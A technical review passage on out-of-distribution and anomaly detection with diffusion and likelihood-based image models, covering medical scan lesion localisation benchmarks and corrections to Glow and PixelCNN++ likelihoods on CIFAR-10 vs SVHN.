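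A single model can work on datasets it was not trained on because these statistics measure how a trained denoiser responds to properties of an image such as texture, layout and symmetry. The detector then uses the fitted density or the reference images to determine which values are normal. The diffusion model resembles a pretrained encoder with very few features. A high AUROC from a CelebA model on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN is evidence that the model responds differently to photographs and house numbers. Both datasets are unfamiliar to the model, so the result is not evidence that it can separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

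Training on the ID dataset still helps, as the results for SVHN and CelebA show, but hardly at all when the OOD images resemble the ID ones. On CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, even the model trained on CIFAR-10 reached only 0.604. On OpenOOD's near-OOD sets for CIFAR-10, the ImageNet version of DiffPath-6D averaged 0.607, while nearest neighbours on a classifier's features reached 0.907. DiffPath-6D did better with ImageNet-200 as the ID dataset, scoring 0.845 against 0.818 for the best of four classifier-based detectors, but its diffusion model had been trained on ImageNet, the larger dataset from which ImageNet-200 is drawn.

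## Medical imaging studies: finding and locating abnormalities

A hospital could use an out-of-distribution detector to reject scans that its software was not built to process, such as a scan of the wrong organ, or to mark a tumour inside a valid brain scan. Diffusion models detect scans of the wrong organ almost perfectly in published tests, but marking lesions is much harder. The best recent methods outline large, bright tumours fairly well and small lesions poorly, and simpler models sometimes do as well or better.

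### Rejecting scans that do not belong

Graham and colleagues tested DDPM-OOD, which reconstructs an image from many noise levels, on MedNIST, a collection of 64×64 medical images in six classes of 10,000 each. They trained one model per class and treated the other five classes as OOD. The table gives the AUROCs.

| ID class | Glow likelihood | Density of States | Autoencoder | DDPM-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
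| Abdomen CT | 0.929 | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.997 |
| Breast MRI | 0.987 | 0.998 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Chest CT | 0.971 | 0.992 | 0.956 | 0.993 |
| Chest X-ray | 0.549 | 0.765 | 0.969 | 1.000 |
| Hand X-ray | 0.736 | 0.889 | 0.895 | 0.999 |
| Head CT | 0.960 | 0.999 | 0.900 | 0.997 |

DDPM-OOD never scores below 0.993, and it did at least as well when Graham and colleagues enlarged the images to 128×128. Using many noise levels helps, since a version that reconstructed from a single level reached only 0.877 on head CT. But these classes are easy to tell apart, since even the plain autoencoder, which scored 0.032 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, never scores below 0.895 here.

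CT and MRI scans are three-dimensional, and a head scan can have over six million voxels (3D pixels), too many for an ordinary diffusion model. In *Unsupervised 3D out-of-distribution detection with latent diffusion models*, Graham, Pinaya and colleagues (2023) therefore compressed each scan into a much smaller grid of codes and trained the diffusion model on the codes. To score a scan, they added noise to its codes at 50 levels, denoised them, decoded the results and compared them with the original scan. For comparison, they also trained a transformer to predict the codes one after another and used its likelihood as the detection score.

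Both models were trained on 614 head CTs. The ID test scans were 47 head CTs from a separate collection, so the detectors had to classify scans from a new source as ID. The OOD data were scans of other organs, MRI scans, and head CTs that the researchers damaged to imitate errors in scanning or processing. The column headings give the factor by which the codes reduce the number of grid positions.

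| OOD scans | Transformer likelihood, 512× | Transformer likelihood, 4,096× | Diffusion, 64× | Diffusion, 512× | Diffusion, 4,096× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung CT | 0.890 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Head MRI | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.720 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Hippocampus MRI | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.035 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Head CT, top slices missing | 0.286 | 0.976 | 0.461 | 0.946 | 0.998 |
| Head CT, brightness cut to 1% | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.003 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
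| Head CT, flipped left to right | 0.494 | 0.511 | 0.535 | 0.612 | 0.586 |
| Head CT, faint noise | 0.481 | 0.507 | 0.597 | 0.593 | 0.545 |

At the two stronger compression levels, the diffusion detector perfectly detected all ten sets of scans from other organs or scanner types. At 512×, the transformer showed the usual inversion, assigning higher likelihoods to dark or partly empty scans than to real head CTs. Graham and colleagues attribute this to the high likelihood that such models give blank regions.

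Reconstruction has the same weakness when the compression is mild. At 64× compression, the diffusion detector scored almost every darkened scan as more in-distribution than a normal one. Graham and colleagues suggest that milder compression leaves a larger grid, and a fixed amount of noise hides less of it, so the model could reconstruct these nearly black scans accurately from many noise levels. They propose adjusting the noise to the size of the grid.

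No version reliably detected a left–right flip, which is understandable because the two sides of a head look alike. A flip would still be a serious error in a hospital because it makes a tumour appear on the wrong side. Scoring a scan took under 30 seconds, fast enough to run before other software. *Deep learning-based self-supervised detection and localization of magnetic resonance imaging anomalies* places a similar check, which doesn't use a diffusion model, before the automated steps of radiotherapy planning.

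### Restoring a healthy-looking scan

Most diffusion methods for marking lesions follow the same procedure:

1. Train a diffusion model on scans of healthy people.
2. Add noise to a patient's scan, up to a chosen level.
3. Denoise it. The model has only learned healthy anatomy, so it should replace the lesion with healthy-looking tissue.
4. Subtract the restored scan from the original. The result is a map of differences, called an anomaly map.
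5. Mark every pixel where the difference exceeds a threshold.

Nobody has to outline lesions for training, and the same model could in principle find any disease. But the noise must be strong enough to hide the lesion, or the model restores it along with everything else. If the noise is too strong, the model also generates new healthy anatomy, such as differently shaped folds in the brain's surface, and the anomaly map shows differences all over the brain.

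The best noise level varies from patient to patient. In *AnoDDPM*, Wyatt, Leach and colleagues (2022) tried all thousand levels on two patients with large tumours and found that the best levels were far apart. They concluded that the best level depends on more than the size of the lesion.

### Measuring overlap with an expert's outline

Studies usually compare the marked pixels with an expert's outline using the Dice score. If $A$ is the set of pixels that the method marked and $B$ the set inside the outline, then

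$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

The Dice score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. AUROC is less informative here because lesions are small. Suppose a scan has 10,000 pixels, of which 100 belong to a lesion, and a method marks 90 of these along with 5% of the healthy pixels. Those rates would look good on a ROC curve. But the method has marked 495 healthy pixels, so only 15% of the marked pixels are in the lesion, and the Dice score is 180/685, or 0.26.

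Dice depends on the threshold, and many studies choose the one that gives the highest score on the test scans. Finding this "best-possible Dice" requires the experts' outlines, which a hospital would not have for a new patient. Average precision requires no such choice because it summarises precision, the share of marked pixels that belong to lesions, over all thresholds. As the threshold falls, the method finds more of the lesion, usually at lower precision. Ranking the pixels at random gives an average precision of about the lesion's share of all pixels, or 0.01 in the example.

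### Noise that hides large lesions

Wyatt and colleagues argue that ordinary Gaussian noise is unsuited to this task. It hides large features last, so the denoiser can still recover a large tumour's overall brightness by averaging over its pixels, and it therefore restores the tumour.

AnoDDPM replaces Gaussian noise with simplex noise, a smooth random pattern used in computer graphics to draw landscapes. The noise is the sum of six layers, from broad blotches to fine grain, each 0.8 times as strong as the one before. The broad blotches brighten or darken whole regions and cannot be removed by averaging, so the model has to predict what belongs in a region from its surroundings.

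Wyatt and colleagues trained diffusion models on 100 MRI scans of healthy people and tested them on 22 scans with tumours, using four slices from each. They noised each slice to level 250 of 1,000 and marked pixels whose squared reconstruction error exceeded 0.5. The average Dice score was 0.383 with simplex noise and 0.009 with Gaussian noise. Two older methods scored 0.252 and 0.128, but the comparison with them is uneven because they worked on 64×64 regions or slices. Wyatt and colleagues also chose level 250 because it worked best on the tumour scans.

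The gap between the two kinds of noise is probably smaller than it looks, because a threshold of 0.5 may suit one better than the other. But simplex noise still has an advantage, at least for large lesions. In *Unsupervised Brain Anomaly Detection as a Bayesian Inverse Problem with Diffusion Prior*, Roy, Dorent and Burgos (2026) reran AnoDDPM on 819 slices with large tumours, using the best threshold for each kind of noise. Simplex noise scored 0.631 and Gaussian noise 0.367.

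The benefit of simplex noise does not extend to every task. When Graham and colleagues adapted AnoDDPM to judge whole images, simplex noise made detection worse, so they went back to Gaussian noise. *Diffusion Models for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Fetal Brain Ultrasound* (2024) found that simplex noise gave the best detection of abnormal scans, with an AUROC of 0.708, but left visible artefacts and restored healthy scans much less accurately than Gaussian noise did.

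Simplex noise also departs from the theory behind the DDPM, whose derivation relies on Gaussian noising steps. *Patch2Loc* (2025) points out that simplex noise is generated by an algorithm, with no known probability distribution for each step. AnoDDPM still learns to remove noise of various strengths, which is all that restoration requires, but the formulas that turn a denoiser's errors into a likelihood no longer apply to it.

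### Changing only part of the scan

Other methods try to protect healthy tissue by limiting what the model can change. Pinaya and colleagues (2022) first locate suspicious regions and then regenerate only those. They compress the scan into codes, add noise at several levels and average the differences the diffusion model detects into a heat map. A threshold turns the heat map into a mask, and the model fills in the masked codes using the rest of the scan as context.

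*Patched Diffusion Models for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain MRI* (Behrendt et al., 2023) adds noise to one patch of a slice at a time. The rest of the slice stays free of noise, so the model can use the patient's own anatomy to restore the patch. The restored patches are then combined into a complete, healthy-looking slice.

AutoDDPM (Bercea et al., 2023) first restores the scan using strong noise and marks where the result differs from the original. It then puts the restored tissue in those places, keeps the original everywhere else, and blends the two with a second, weaker round of noise. The same group's THOR (2024) makes its corrections during denoising. At intermediate steps, it compares the emerging image with the original scan and puts original tissue back where the two largely agree.

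In *Diffusion Models for Medical Anomaly Detection*, Wolleb and colleagues (2022) add noise to the scan deterministically, which preserves more of the patient's anatomy than random noise does. As they restore the scan, a classifier trained to tell healthy from diseased scans guides each denoising step towards "healthy". The method requires training scans labelled as healthy or diseased, though the labels need not show where the disease is, so the task is easier than finding diseases that nobody labelled.

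Roy and colleagues assume that a patient's scan matches some healthy scan except where a mask marks an abnormality, and they estimate the healthy scan and the mask together. Their algorithm starts from strong noise and alternates between two steps as the noise decreases. The first step moves the healthy scan towards both the diffusion model's prediction and the unmasked parts of the patient's scan. The second extends the mask to places where the prediction and the patient's scan differ by more than the model's usual uncertainty. A further term keeps the mask smooth, because lesions are usually connected regions.

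On large tumours, the full method had a best-possible Dice score of 0.723. Without the mask, the score was 0 because the algorithm reproduced the tumour. With the mask but without the smoothing term, the score was 0.466.

Without smoothing, the new method would do worse than AnoDDPM and THOR, which scored 0.631 and 0.626 on the same slices using plain difference maps. Part of its advantage may therefore come from smoothing, which other methods could also use.

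### Anomaly maps without a restored scan

Diffusion models can also produce an anomaly map directly. Frotscher, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection using Aggregated Normative Diffusion*, propose ANDi, which adds many different levels of noise to a scan and takes a single denoising step from each noisy version. At every pixel, it compares the network's predicted step with the ideal step, which it can compute because it has the clean scan. The ELBO sums these same squared differences, so ANDi in effect maps which parts of the scan lower the likelihood most.

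ANDi combines the errors from different noise levels with a geometric mean instead of a sum. Suppose one pixel has errors of 1 and 100 at two levels, and another has errors of 40 at both. A sum ranks the first pixel as more abnormal, at 101 against 80. The geometric mean is 10 for the first and 40 for the second, so it favours pixels that look abnormal at every level over those with a single large error.

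Mahmood, Oliva and Styner had earlier used score norms on whole images. *Localizing Anomalies via Multiscale Score Matching Analysis* (2024) applies them to small patches. The diffusion model computes the score of a 3D scan at several noise levels, and the method records the score's norm (its length) within each patch. A normalizing flow then learns which combinations of norms are usual in healthy children. The flow also receives the patch's position and a summary of the whole scan, because a value that is normal at the edge of the brain may be unusual in the middle.

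The training data were 1,320 brain scans, and the test data were 165 other scans from the same studies, with simulated multiple-sclerosis lesions added. Because the lesions were simulated, differences in scanners or patients cannot explain good results. The baselines included checkerboard inpainting and restoration from noise, both using the same diffusion model.

| Method | Share of lesions found | Share of marked regions that touch a lesion |
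|---|---|---|
| Patch score norms | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Noise and restore | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Checkerboard inpainting | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Autoencoder | 0.44 | 0.19 |

Patch score norms also took at most about a tenth of the time the restoration methods took. But Mahmood and colleagues chose the threshold separately for each scan, using the true lesion outline. They did this for every method, so the ranking is informative, but nobody could obtain these rates on a new patient. They also enlarged every marked region, then counted it as correct if it touched a lesion at a single voxel. The lesions came from one simulator, with their brightness increased by half, so real lesions may be fainter and less uniform.

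### How simple methods compare

Tumours and multiple-sclerosis lesions usually appear bright on FLAIR, a common type of MRI scan. Meissen, Kaissis and Rueckert (2021) showed in *Challenging Current Semi-Supervised Anomaly Segmentation Methods for Brain MRI* that marking the brightest pixels of a FLAIR scan gave better Dice scores than several machine-learning methods. Their comparison predates the diffusion methods above, but it applies to any study that tests only on bright lesions, because a model could do well on them without having learned what a healthy brain looks like.

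Kascenas and colleagues made a more direct comparison with diffusion in *The role of noise in denoising models for anomaly detection* (2023). They reran AnoDDPM and the method of Pinaya and colleagues alongside their own denoising autoencoder, a network that removes noise in one pass. The autoencoder trains on healthy scans with coarse noise, which they make by drawing random values on a small grid and enlarging it to the size of the scan. The resulting blotches hide large regions, as simplex noise does. They averaged AnoDDPM over five restorations, each with 250 denoising steps.

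*A Survey of Emerging Applications of Diffusion Probabilistic Models in MRI* (2023) reports that, on head MRI and CT, coarse noise worked better than Gaussian or simplex noise, and a simple autoencoder with the best noise outperformed the diffusion models. The diffusion models produced more convincing healthy-looking scans, but this did not help them find lesions.

Roy and colleagues' results support this and also show its limits. They trained on healthy FLAIR scans and tested on scans with tumours, then repeated the experiment with PET scans, which measure how much sugar the brain uses. For the PET test, they halved the signal in certain regions of healthy scans to imitate Alzheimer's disease. The table gives best-possible Dice scores. IterMask² hides a region, fills it in and shrinks the hidden region step by step until it fits the abnormality.

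| Method | Large tumours | Medium tumours | Simulated Alzheimer's | Slices per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising autoencoder | 0.686 | 0.669 | 0.473 | 297 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.563 | 0.483 | 0.619 | 535 |
| IterMask² | 0.787 | 0.710 | 0.401 | 109 |
| AnoDDPM, simplex noise | 0.631 | 0.515 | 0.409 | 2.5 |
| AutoDDPM | 0.447 | 0.452 | 0.098 | 1.2 |
| THOR | 0.626 | 0.503 | 0.430 | 2.1 |
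| Roy and colleagues | 0.723 | 0.638 | 0.657 | 2.8 |

The denoising autoencoder beats every earlier diffusion method in all three tests and runs more than a hundred times faster. It also beats the new diffusion method on medium tumours. But no simple method does well on all the tests. IterMask² is the best on tumours but one of the worst on PET, where the abnormality is a faint dimming over a wide area. A variational autoencoder does better on PET, although its restorations are blurry.

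In *Evaluating normative representation learning in generative AI for robust anomaly detection*, Bercea, Wiestler and colleagues (2025) argue that some methods are tuned to bright lesions or use noise chosen to suit large tumours, so they can score best on a tumour benchmark but fail on other diseases. They make the same criticism of methods trained on artificial lesions or on scans labelled as healthy or diseased.

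### A test on 171 abnormalities

Bercea and colleagues therefore tested a wider range of conditions. They trained on MRI scans without visible disease, then tested on 171 abnormalities of 13 kinds, including swelling, masses and enlarged ventricles (the brain's fluid-filled spaces), and on scans with stroke lesions. In the table, an abnormality counts as found if the method marked at least 10% of the pixels in the expert's box. The F1 score also penalises false alarms. The last column gives the best possible Dice score.

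| Method | Found, of 171 | F1 | Dice on strokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 90 | 0.116 | 0.058 |
| AnoDDPM, Gaussian noise | 114 | 0.146 | 0.082 |
| AnoDDPM, simplex noise | 133 | 0.231 | 0.178 |
| Patch-wise diffusion | 153 | 0.276 | 0.170 |
| PHANES | 157 | 0.391 | 0.218 |
| AutoDDPM | 159 | 0.415 | 0.183 |

Methods that change only part of the scan found the most abnormalities. PHANES, which uses masks without a diffusion model, did about as well as AutoDDPM, so the masks may matter more than the diffusion. The 10% rule is lenient, and the F1 score shows that many marked pixels were healthy, so the problem is further from solved than finding 159 of 171 abnormalities suggests.

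The group that ran this test also developed AutoDDPM and PHANES. AutoDDPM did much worse when Roy and colleagues tested it on other types of scan and tuned every method on healthy scans only. Either difference could explain the worse result. The result on 171 abnormalities therefore does not show that AutoDDPM works well on unfamiliar data without adjustment.

Bercea and colleagues also propose measuring the restored scans themselves. One of their measures is the harmonic mean of the similarity to the original in healthy regions and the drop in similarity inside lesions. A method scores close to zero if it copies the scan or changes everything equally. Scores on this measure predicted detection well across the methods, partly by construction, because a restoration that changes lesions and little else produces a good anomaly map.

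They then asked 16 radiologists, 13 of them still in training, to rate 180 images each for how real, clear and healthy they looked. The images were a mix of real scans without visible disease and restorations from five methods. Real scans scored only slightly higher for realism, and AutoDDPM's restorations often passed as real. However, its restorations and those of patch-wise diffusion looked less healthy, particularly where a large lesion had to be removed.

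The study shows that the restorations are believable but not that they are useful, because the radiologists did not use an anomaly map to make a diagnosis. A believable restoration could mislead a radiologist if the model has removed a normal variation or kept part of a tumour.

### Larger tests across scanners and diseases

Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers (2025) ran the largest of these comparisons in *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*. They trained eight methods on nearly 3,000 healthy scans from six scanners, covering ages 6 to 89, and tested them on tumours, strokes, multiple sclerosis and white-matter damage. They fixed each threshold before testing, using a separate set of about 92 scans. The table gives Dice scores at those thresholds. T1 and T2 are types of MRI scan, and tumours usually stand out more on T2.

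| Lesions | Disyre | ANDi | FAE | PatchCore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours, T2 | 0.645 | 0.425 | 0.467 | 0.372 |
| Tumours, T1 | 0.264 | 0.232 | 0.437 | 0.321 |
| Strokes, T1, scanners used in training | 0.432 | 0.281 | 0.183 | 0.148 |
| Strokes, T1, new scanners | 0.384 | 0.209 | 0.166 | 0.149 |
| Multiple sclerosis, T2 | 0.172 | 0.104 | 0.031 | 0.015 |
| White-matter damage, T1 | 0.109 | 0.052 | 0.016 | 0.049 |

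FAE and PatchCore work on features from networks trained on ordinary photographs. FAE tries to reconstruct the features, while PatchCore measures their distance from features of healthy scans. In a 2023 benchmark, Lagogiannis and colleagues found that feature-based methods performed best. Frotscher and colleagues attribute the change to rapid progress in generative methods since then. However, FAE still does better than ANDi on tumours in both types of scan.

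The leading method, Disyre, is only loosely a diffusion model. Its designers replaced the noise with artificial lesions of varying shape, texture and brightness, and trained a network to remove them gradually. Its success could come from the lesions, the gradual removal or both. Frotscher and colleagues found that its success also depends heavily on how Disyre distorts and recolours its training scans. They also developed ANDi, which came second overall and is closer to a standard diffusion model. The benchmark did not include AnoDDPM, AutoDDPM or THOR.

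Smoothing again makes a large difference. Replacing each voxel with the median of its neighbourhood raised ANDi's best-possible Dice on T2 tumours from 0.359 to 0.453. This gain is larger than many of the differences between methods in other papers, so a comparison that smooths only some of the maps is weak evidence about the models that produced them.

Fixing the threshold in advance hardly affected scores on large lesions but lowered them on small ones. PatchCore's score on multiple sclerosis in T2 scans fell from 0.058 to 0.015, and Disyre's from 0.205 to 0.172. Even these thresholds rely on examples of every disease in the test, and a user looking for an unexpected disease would not have those examples.

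Disyre and ANDi lost accuracy on images from scanners absent from the training data, especially for large strokes, while the feature-based methods were mostly unaffected. A generative model learns how healthy tissue looks on particular scanners, so it may flag differences caused by another scanner as disease.

In healthy people, every method also falsely marked more voxels as abnormal in older brains than in younger ones, and more in men's brains than in women's. Age changes the brain in ways that can resemble disease, so a single threshold for everyone will mark some of those changes as abnormal. The best methods had the smallest differences between the sexes.

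Collecting more healthy scans may not help much. When Frotscher and colleagues trained on only 92 scans, about 3% of the total, nearly all the methods found lesions as well as they did when trained on the full set. A model can learn from healthy scans how healthy people vary, but not which departures from that variation are harmful.

### From stored scans to clinical use

These studies all use stored scans, and most of the lesion tests include only scans known to contain a lesion. Bercea and colleagues, for example, excluded 215 stroke patients whose middle slice showed no visible abnormality, along with 20 scans with unlabelled artefacts. Roy and colleagues used one tumour slice per patient in each size group. Selecting scans this way is reasonable for comparing outlines, but it leaves out the first decision a hospital has to make, which is whether anything is wrong.

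False alarms matter much more once healthy people are included. Suppose 200 of 10,000 scans contain an unexpected lesion, and a detector flags 90% of these and 10% of the normal scans. It would flag 180 scans with lesions and 980 without, so about 84% of its alerts would be false. These rates can't be calculated from the Dice scores above.

Bercea and colleagues note that expert outlines of strokes often include healthy tissue around the damage, so a method that restores only the damaged tissue gets a lower Dice score than one that marks the whole area. Neuroradiologists who checked the test scans also could not see some of the labelled lesions in the chosen slices.

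A system might be useful without outlining abnormalities accurately. Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Emergency triage of brain computed tomography via anomaly detection*, used a generative adversarial network, an older kind of image generator, to move suspicious emergency CT scans up the radiologists' list. A similar trial of a diffusion model would need to measure how much sooner radiologists reach urgent scans and how much longer other patients wait.

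## Flow and autoregressive baselines after correction

A diffusion detector can easily beat Glow's raw likelihood on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, because Glow trained on CIFAR-10 assigns higher likelihood to SVHN. By 2021 researchers had corrected that likelihood in several ways, and the best corrections reach AUROCs above 0.95 on this pair without a diffusion model. Other corrections scored as highly in their original papers but failed when different groups ran them on different models.

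### Subtracting the likelihood of a more general model

Several corrections compare the trained model's likelihood with that of a second model of images in general. As Zhang and Wischik argue, these are all likelihood ratios between two datasets and differ mainly in how they construct the second dataset.

*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* treats an image as a background plus a meaningful part, such as an object. If the two parts are independent, their log-likelihoods add up, and a large plain background can dominate the total. The method therefore trains a second "background" model, with the same architecture, on damaged copies of the ID images. Each pixel value in a copy has a fixed chance, usually 10% to 20%, of changing to a random other value. This destroys objects but leaves general statistics such as the amount of empty space. The detection score is

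$$\text{LLR}(\mathbf{x}) = \log p_\theta(\mathbf{x}) - \log p_{\text{bg}}(\mathbf{x})$$

and a low value marks an image as OOD. If both models describe the background equally well, its contribution cancels.

FashionMNIST fits this account closely, because its images have black backgrounds. The share of black pixels in an image correlates with its likelihood under PixelCNN++ at 0.85. The ratio raised the AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994 on FashionMNIST vs MNIST, and from 0.095 to 0.931 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN. The standard error also rose, from 0.003 to 0.032, so the ratio varies much more between training runs than the likelihood.

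The rate of damage needs tuning, and for the SVHN experiment the researchers tuned it on grey versions of CIFAR-10 photographs, which can be made without any OOD data. But removing colour also makes an image simpler, so tuning on grey images favours settings that detect simple images.

The researchers developed the method for DNA, where the likelihood of a bacterial sequence depends heavily on how many of its letters are G or C. The ratio raised the AUROC for recognising unknown bacteria only from 0.626 to 0.755.

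A later method, from *On the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (2021), compares two autoregressive models trained on the same undamaged images. The full model predicts each pixel from all the earlier ones, while the local model uses only earlier pixels nearby:

$$\log p_{\text{full}}(\mathbf{x}) - \log p_{\text{local}}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{i=1}^{D} \log \frac{p_{\text{full}}(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})}{p_{\text{local}}(x_i \mid \text{earlier pixels near } i)}$$

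The local model can learn smoothness and texture, which many kinds of image share, but not the layout of a whole image. The ratio therefore measures how much the wider context helps predict the image. Goodier and Campbell's diffusion ratio uses low-noise denoising errors for a similar purpose.

### Compression as the second model

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, replace the second model with an ordinary lossless image compressor, which needs no training. If $L(\mathbf{x})$ is the compressed size in bits per dimension, the detection score is

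$$S(\mathbf{x}) = -\frac{1}{D}\log_2 p_\theta(\mathbf{x}) - L(\mathbf{x})$$

and a high value marks an image as OOD. A compressor that reduces an image to $N$ bits in effect assigns it a probability of $2^{-N}$, so $S$ is also a log-likelihood ratio.

The example below uses the average NLLs of the 2018 Glow model. The compressed sizes are invented for illustration.

| Bits per dimension | CIFAR-10 photograph | SVHN house number |
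|---|---|---|
| NLL under Glow | 3.46 | 2.39 |
| Compressed size (illustrative) | 4.60 | 2.90 |
| $S$ | −1.14 | −0.51 |

The house number has the lower NLL but the higher $S$, so the correction reverses the ranking. Glow uses 1.14 fewer bits per dimension than the compressor on the kind of image it was trained on, but only 0.51 fewer on the house number. If a cruder compressor used 3.70 bits per dimension on the house number, that image's $S$ would be −1.31, below the other image's −1.14, and the correction would fail.

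Serrà and colleagues also suggest a natural threshold of 0, rejecting any image with a higher $S$. In this example, it would accept both images, because Glow encodes even the unfamiliar one more compactly than the compressor does. AUROC would not reveal this mistake, because it measures only the ranking.

The evidence that complexity drives the likelihood is strong. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood across all the test datasets was −0.90 or stronger. Compressed size alone gave an AUROC of 0.077 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, almost the same as Glow's 0.083. Serrà and colleagues simplified images of random noise by averaging larger and larger blocks of pixels, and the likelihood rose as the blocks grew. However, averaging also pulls every colour towards mid-grey, so the loss of detail is not the only change.

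The corrected AUROC depends on the compressor, as the results for three lossless formats show.

| Pair and model | PNG | JPEG2000 | FLIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, Glow | 0.787 | 0.974 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, PixelCNN++ | 0.787 | 0.965 | 0.929 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CelebA, Glow | 0.794 | 0.701 | 0.863 |
| FashionMNIST vs MNIST, Glow | 0.841 | 0.493 | 0.997 |

JPEG2000 gives the best result on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN but is no better than guessing on FashionMNIST vs MNIST. FLIF almost always produced the smallest files, so a designer can reasonably choose it without seeing OOD data.

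Serrà and colleagues also report that larger models tend to detect better. For three sizes of Glow, they list AUROCs of 0.765, 0.783 and 0.950 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, all labelled as PNG results. But 0.950 is the largest model's FLIF result. Its PNG result, in the table above, is 0.787, which removes most of the apparent benefit of size.

The ID scores for these baselines come from training images, which can inflate an AUROC. Glow's corrected score separated CIFAR-10's own test images from its training images with an AUROC of 0.618, where 0.5 would be ideal. Part of its 0.736 on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 is therefore probably due to Glow having been trained on those exact CIFAR-10 images. PixelCNN++ scored 0.514 on the first comparison and 0.535 on the second.

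### Flagging unusual values instead of low ones

A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the centre, yet nearly all its samples lie about 55 units away. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore test whether the likelihood is close to its usual value. For a batch of $M$ images, the score is

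$$\left|\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p_\theta(\mathbf{x}_m) - H\,\right|$$

where $H$ is the model's entropy. In practice they set $H$ to the average NLL of the training images, which worked better than averaging over the model's own samples. For the threshold, they draw 50 random batches of held-out ID images and take the 99th percentile of their scores.

With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of SVHN images, every batch of ten SVHN images, and about 1% of in-distribution batches. These figures are rejection rates at one threshold, but Serrà and colleagues list the 0.42 in a table of AUROCs, where it looks worse than guessing because chance is 0.5.

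For single images, AUROCs from three groups agree well. They also fit the normal approximation introduced earlier, $A^2 + (1-A)^2$, where $A$ is the likelihood's AUROC.

| Glow trained by | Likelihood | Typicality, predicted | Typicality, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serrà and colleagues | 0.083 | 0.848 | 0.845 |
| Morningstar and colleagues | 0.064 | 0.880 | 0.870 |
| Graham and colleagues | 0.061 | 0.885 | 0.886 |

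The test cannot separate two datasets when their likelihoods overlap. Nalisnick and colleagues found, for example, that a Glow model trained on CelebA gave CIFAR-10 photographs almost the same distribution of likelihoods as faces.

Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, get around this by testing several statistics. For Glow they use the log-likelihood and the two terms that add up to it. Two images can have the same total but very different terms. One version of the method fits a smooth density $q_k$ to the values of each statistic $T_k$ on the training images and adds up the logs:

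$$\text{DoSE}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{k} \log q_k\big(T_k(\mathbf{x})\big)$$

A low value marks an image as OOD. This sum treats the statistics as independent, although any two of them determine the third. Another version avoids this assumption by using a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the usual combinations of values.

On CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, the density version scored 0.973 and the boundary version 0.955. The gain over typicality is clearer on CelebA vs CIFAR-10, where likelihood scored 0.404, typicality 0.634, the density version 0.861, and the boundary version 0.949.

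### Disagreement within an ensemble

Choi and colleagues took another approach in 2018. They trained five Glow models from different random starting points and combined their likelihoods using the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC):

$$\text{WAIC}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[\log p_\theta(\mathbf{x})] - \text{Var}_\theta[\log p_\theta(\mathbf{x})]$$

The mean and variance are over the five models, and a low value marks an image as OOD. Models trained on the same photographs should give nearly the same likelihood for a similar photograph, but their likelihoods for an unfamiliar image may depend on chance differences in training. The variance term lowers the value when the models' likelihoods differ.

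WAIC reached an AUROC of 1.000 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, which surprised Choi and colleagues. In a test with simple Gaussian models, WAIC fell steadily with distance from the centre, as likelihood does, so it should not have flagged images whose likelihood is too high. They suggested that the likelihoods of SVHN images are unusually sensitive to a model's initialization and architecture.

### Which corrections reproduce

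The table collects the results for CIFAR-10 vs SVHN. Both reruns use Glow.

| Score | Original result | Original model | Rerun by Morningstar and colleagues | Rerun by Graham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 0.931 | PixelCNN++ | 0.064 | – |
| Input complexity, FLIF | 0.950 | Glow | – | – |
| Typicality | 42% of pairs flagged | Glow | 0.870 | 0.886 |
| WAIC | 1.000 | Five Glows | 0.143 | 0.060 |
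| Density of states | 0.955 to 0.973 | Glow | – | 0.964 |

WAIC is the clearest failure. In 2019 Nalisnick and colleagues had already tried to reproduce it with five Glows and found that SVHN's scores overlapped with CIFAR-10's or exceeded them. They ruled out differences in the optimiser and stopping rule as explanations. Morningstar and colleagues give WAIC a score of 0.143 in their results table but 0.06 in their discussion. On FashionMNIST vs MNIST, WAIC scored 0.221 with PixelCNN++, whereas Choi and colleagues had obtained 0.766 with VAEs.

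The unit of the log-likelihood may explain part of this, because changing the unit multiplies the mean by some factor and the variance by the square of that factor. Glow's mean log-likelihood is about 2,300 nats (units of natural logarithm) per image higher for SVHN than for photographs. Suppose the five models agree perfectly on photographs, but their log-likelihoods for an SVHN image have a standard deviation of 50 nats. The variance is then 2,500, and subtracting it reverses the ranking. In bits per dimension, the same disagreement gives a variance of about 0.0006, while the gap between the means is 1.08, so WAIC ranks the images almost exactly as likelihood does.

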